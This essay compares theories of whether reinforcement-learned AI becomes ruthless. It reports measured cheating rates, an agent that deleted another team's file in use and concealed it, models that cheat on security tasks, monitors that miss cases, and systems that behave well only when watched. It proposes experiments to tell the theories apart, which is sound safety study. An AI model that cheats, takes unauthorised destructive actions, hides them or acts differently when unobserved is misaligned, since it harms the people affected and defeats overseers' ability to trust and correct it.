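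Byrnes thinks that when someone saves for a car they will buy in three months, the reward mostly starts immediately, because they feel proud of saving and tell their friends how it is going, or imagine telling them. The usual account is that they put up with something unpleasant now for a later reward. Pride in the plan can also explain why an 18-year-old takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor, which past rewards for being a doctor can't explain because the student has never been one.

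This would also explain why most people don't pursue their goals ruthlessly. A plan that their friends would find shameful feels bad from the first step, even if it would work. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes describes someone who takes pride in being honest and so gets a small reward from thinking of themselves as honest. That person has a reason not to lie even when nobody would find out.

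Byrnes has not shown that approval matters this much. The children in green T-shirts followed their group, but the experiments with broken promises suggest that children also care about the marshmallow.

Language models show some of the same restraint, which Byrnes attributes to their imitating people. He expects less restraint from systems that learn mainly from reward. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, he expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following them. It would have no pride to restrain it when nobody was watching. Programmers could try to build in something like approval, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how.

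In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that more capable AI will have to rely on learning by searching for actions that produce a desired result. AI can also do impressive things by imitating people, but Byrnes thinks imitation can't take it far beyond what people already know. An AI that imitates people also picks up their restraint, whereas search favours whatever works, so "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

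Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. People there would invent new sciences and industries, as our ancestors did. To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so they would have to select ideas by their results. Over the centuries, this selection would come to matter far more than the human text they started from.

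One reader objected that people also select ideas by results, but their social instincts stop most of them from being ruthless. Models that start from human text might keep something similar. Another reader, commenting on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, suggested that reinforcement learning may produce a set of attractions and aversions instead of a planner that understands and pursues reward. This resembles how Schmied describes people.

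Language models have solved open problems in mathematics since February 2026, which also weakens the claim that they can't go far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes could reply that a proof is much easier to check than a new industry, and that if reinforcement learning did take language models that far, it would make them ruthless too. The second point can be tested. If it is right, the models' conduct should get worse as reinforcement learning increases, unless developers find a way to prevent it.

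### Why cheating rates differ so much

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

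| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These models probably learned from broadly similar human text, since all the big developers draw on the public web and other large collections. If so, differences in that text can't explain most of the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, and later training is the most likely cause. The differences among Google's models also support this, because models from one company probably share even more of their text.

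But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later training, because developers also filter their training text differently and add different amounts of machine-written material, and their models differ in size and skill. A weaker model may cheat more because it can't do the task honestly, while a stronger one may find more ways to cheat or hide its cheating better. Some models may also detect that they are being tested. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from memorising them, but a model could still detect that a situation looks artificial.

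A low rate in these scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the five models that AISI tested on cybersecurity also came from these companies, and all five cheated. Some of those five were older models, so the developers may have made progress since. Alternatively, models may be more likely to cheat on hard security tasks.

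AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, and treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

Even with these caveats, later training probably explains a significant part of the gap. This supports Schmied's claim that developers can change how models plan, though the highest cheating rate shows that such changes can go badly wrong. The results are also some evidence against the idea that more capable models will inevitably cheat more, since some of the strongest models cheated least. But they don't contradict Byrnes, who expects ruthlessness only where developers haven't found a way to prevent it. A model that has learned not to get caught would also have a low measured cheating rate.

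### What would tell the views apart

The three views differ most about models trained with more reinforcement learning and less human text.

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Schmied | Planning stays patchy, and is good only where text or reward taught it | Flexible long-term planning in areas where neither did |
| Persona selection | Misconduct still resembles that of human or fictional characters, at least while pretraining supplies them | Misconduct that fits no such character |
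| Byrnes | Rules hold mainly where breaking them would be noticed | Honesty when unwatched, without anything like approval built in |

Schmied and Byrnes disagree most sharply about a system that has learned little from people. Schmied imagines an animal as clever as a human but with weaker social rewards, and guesses that it would become very good at getting around and meeting its needs but would never develop general planning. Byrnes expects a sufficiently advanced AI of this kind to plan very well and without scruples.

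Marks and colleagues are less committed. They see good reasons why training would reuse characters a model has already learned, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. But Marks and colleagues accept that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that don't belong to any character. Reinforcement learning grew substantially in 2025, and their impression is that their theory predicted models' behaviour as well as before. *The persona selection model*, a version of their essay on the forum LessWrong, lists how to notice such goals as an open question.

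There are hints that later training changes more than the assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. The user would ask a harmless probability question if it landed heads and request help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. When asked to continue the user's message, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many variants, the pretrained version typically gave the two about equal chances. The assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the model's writing, or the model as a whole may have acquired preferences.

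A better test would give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Researchers could then use built-in shortcuts like Efroni's to compare how often each copy cheats when it seems to be watched and when it doesn't. A gap that widened with training would support Byrnes. Researchers could also check whether the internal patterns linked to dishonest characters still predict the cheating, as Marks and colleagues would expect, and whether the copies plan well on long tasks unlike any they were trained on. Repeating this with models pretrained on less human text would test Schmied's view more directly. Small models would make the experiment affordable, but Byrnes is mainly worried about systems that go far beyond human knowledge, and small models may never show the behaviour he predicts.
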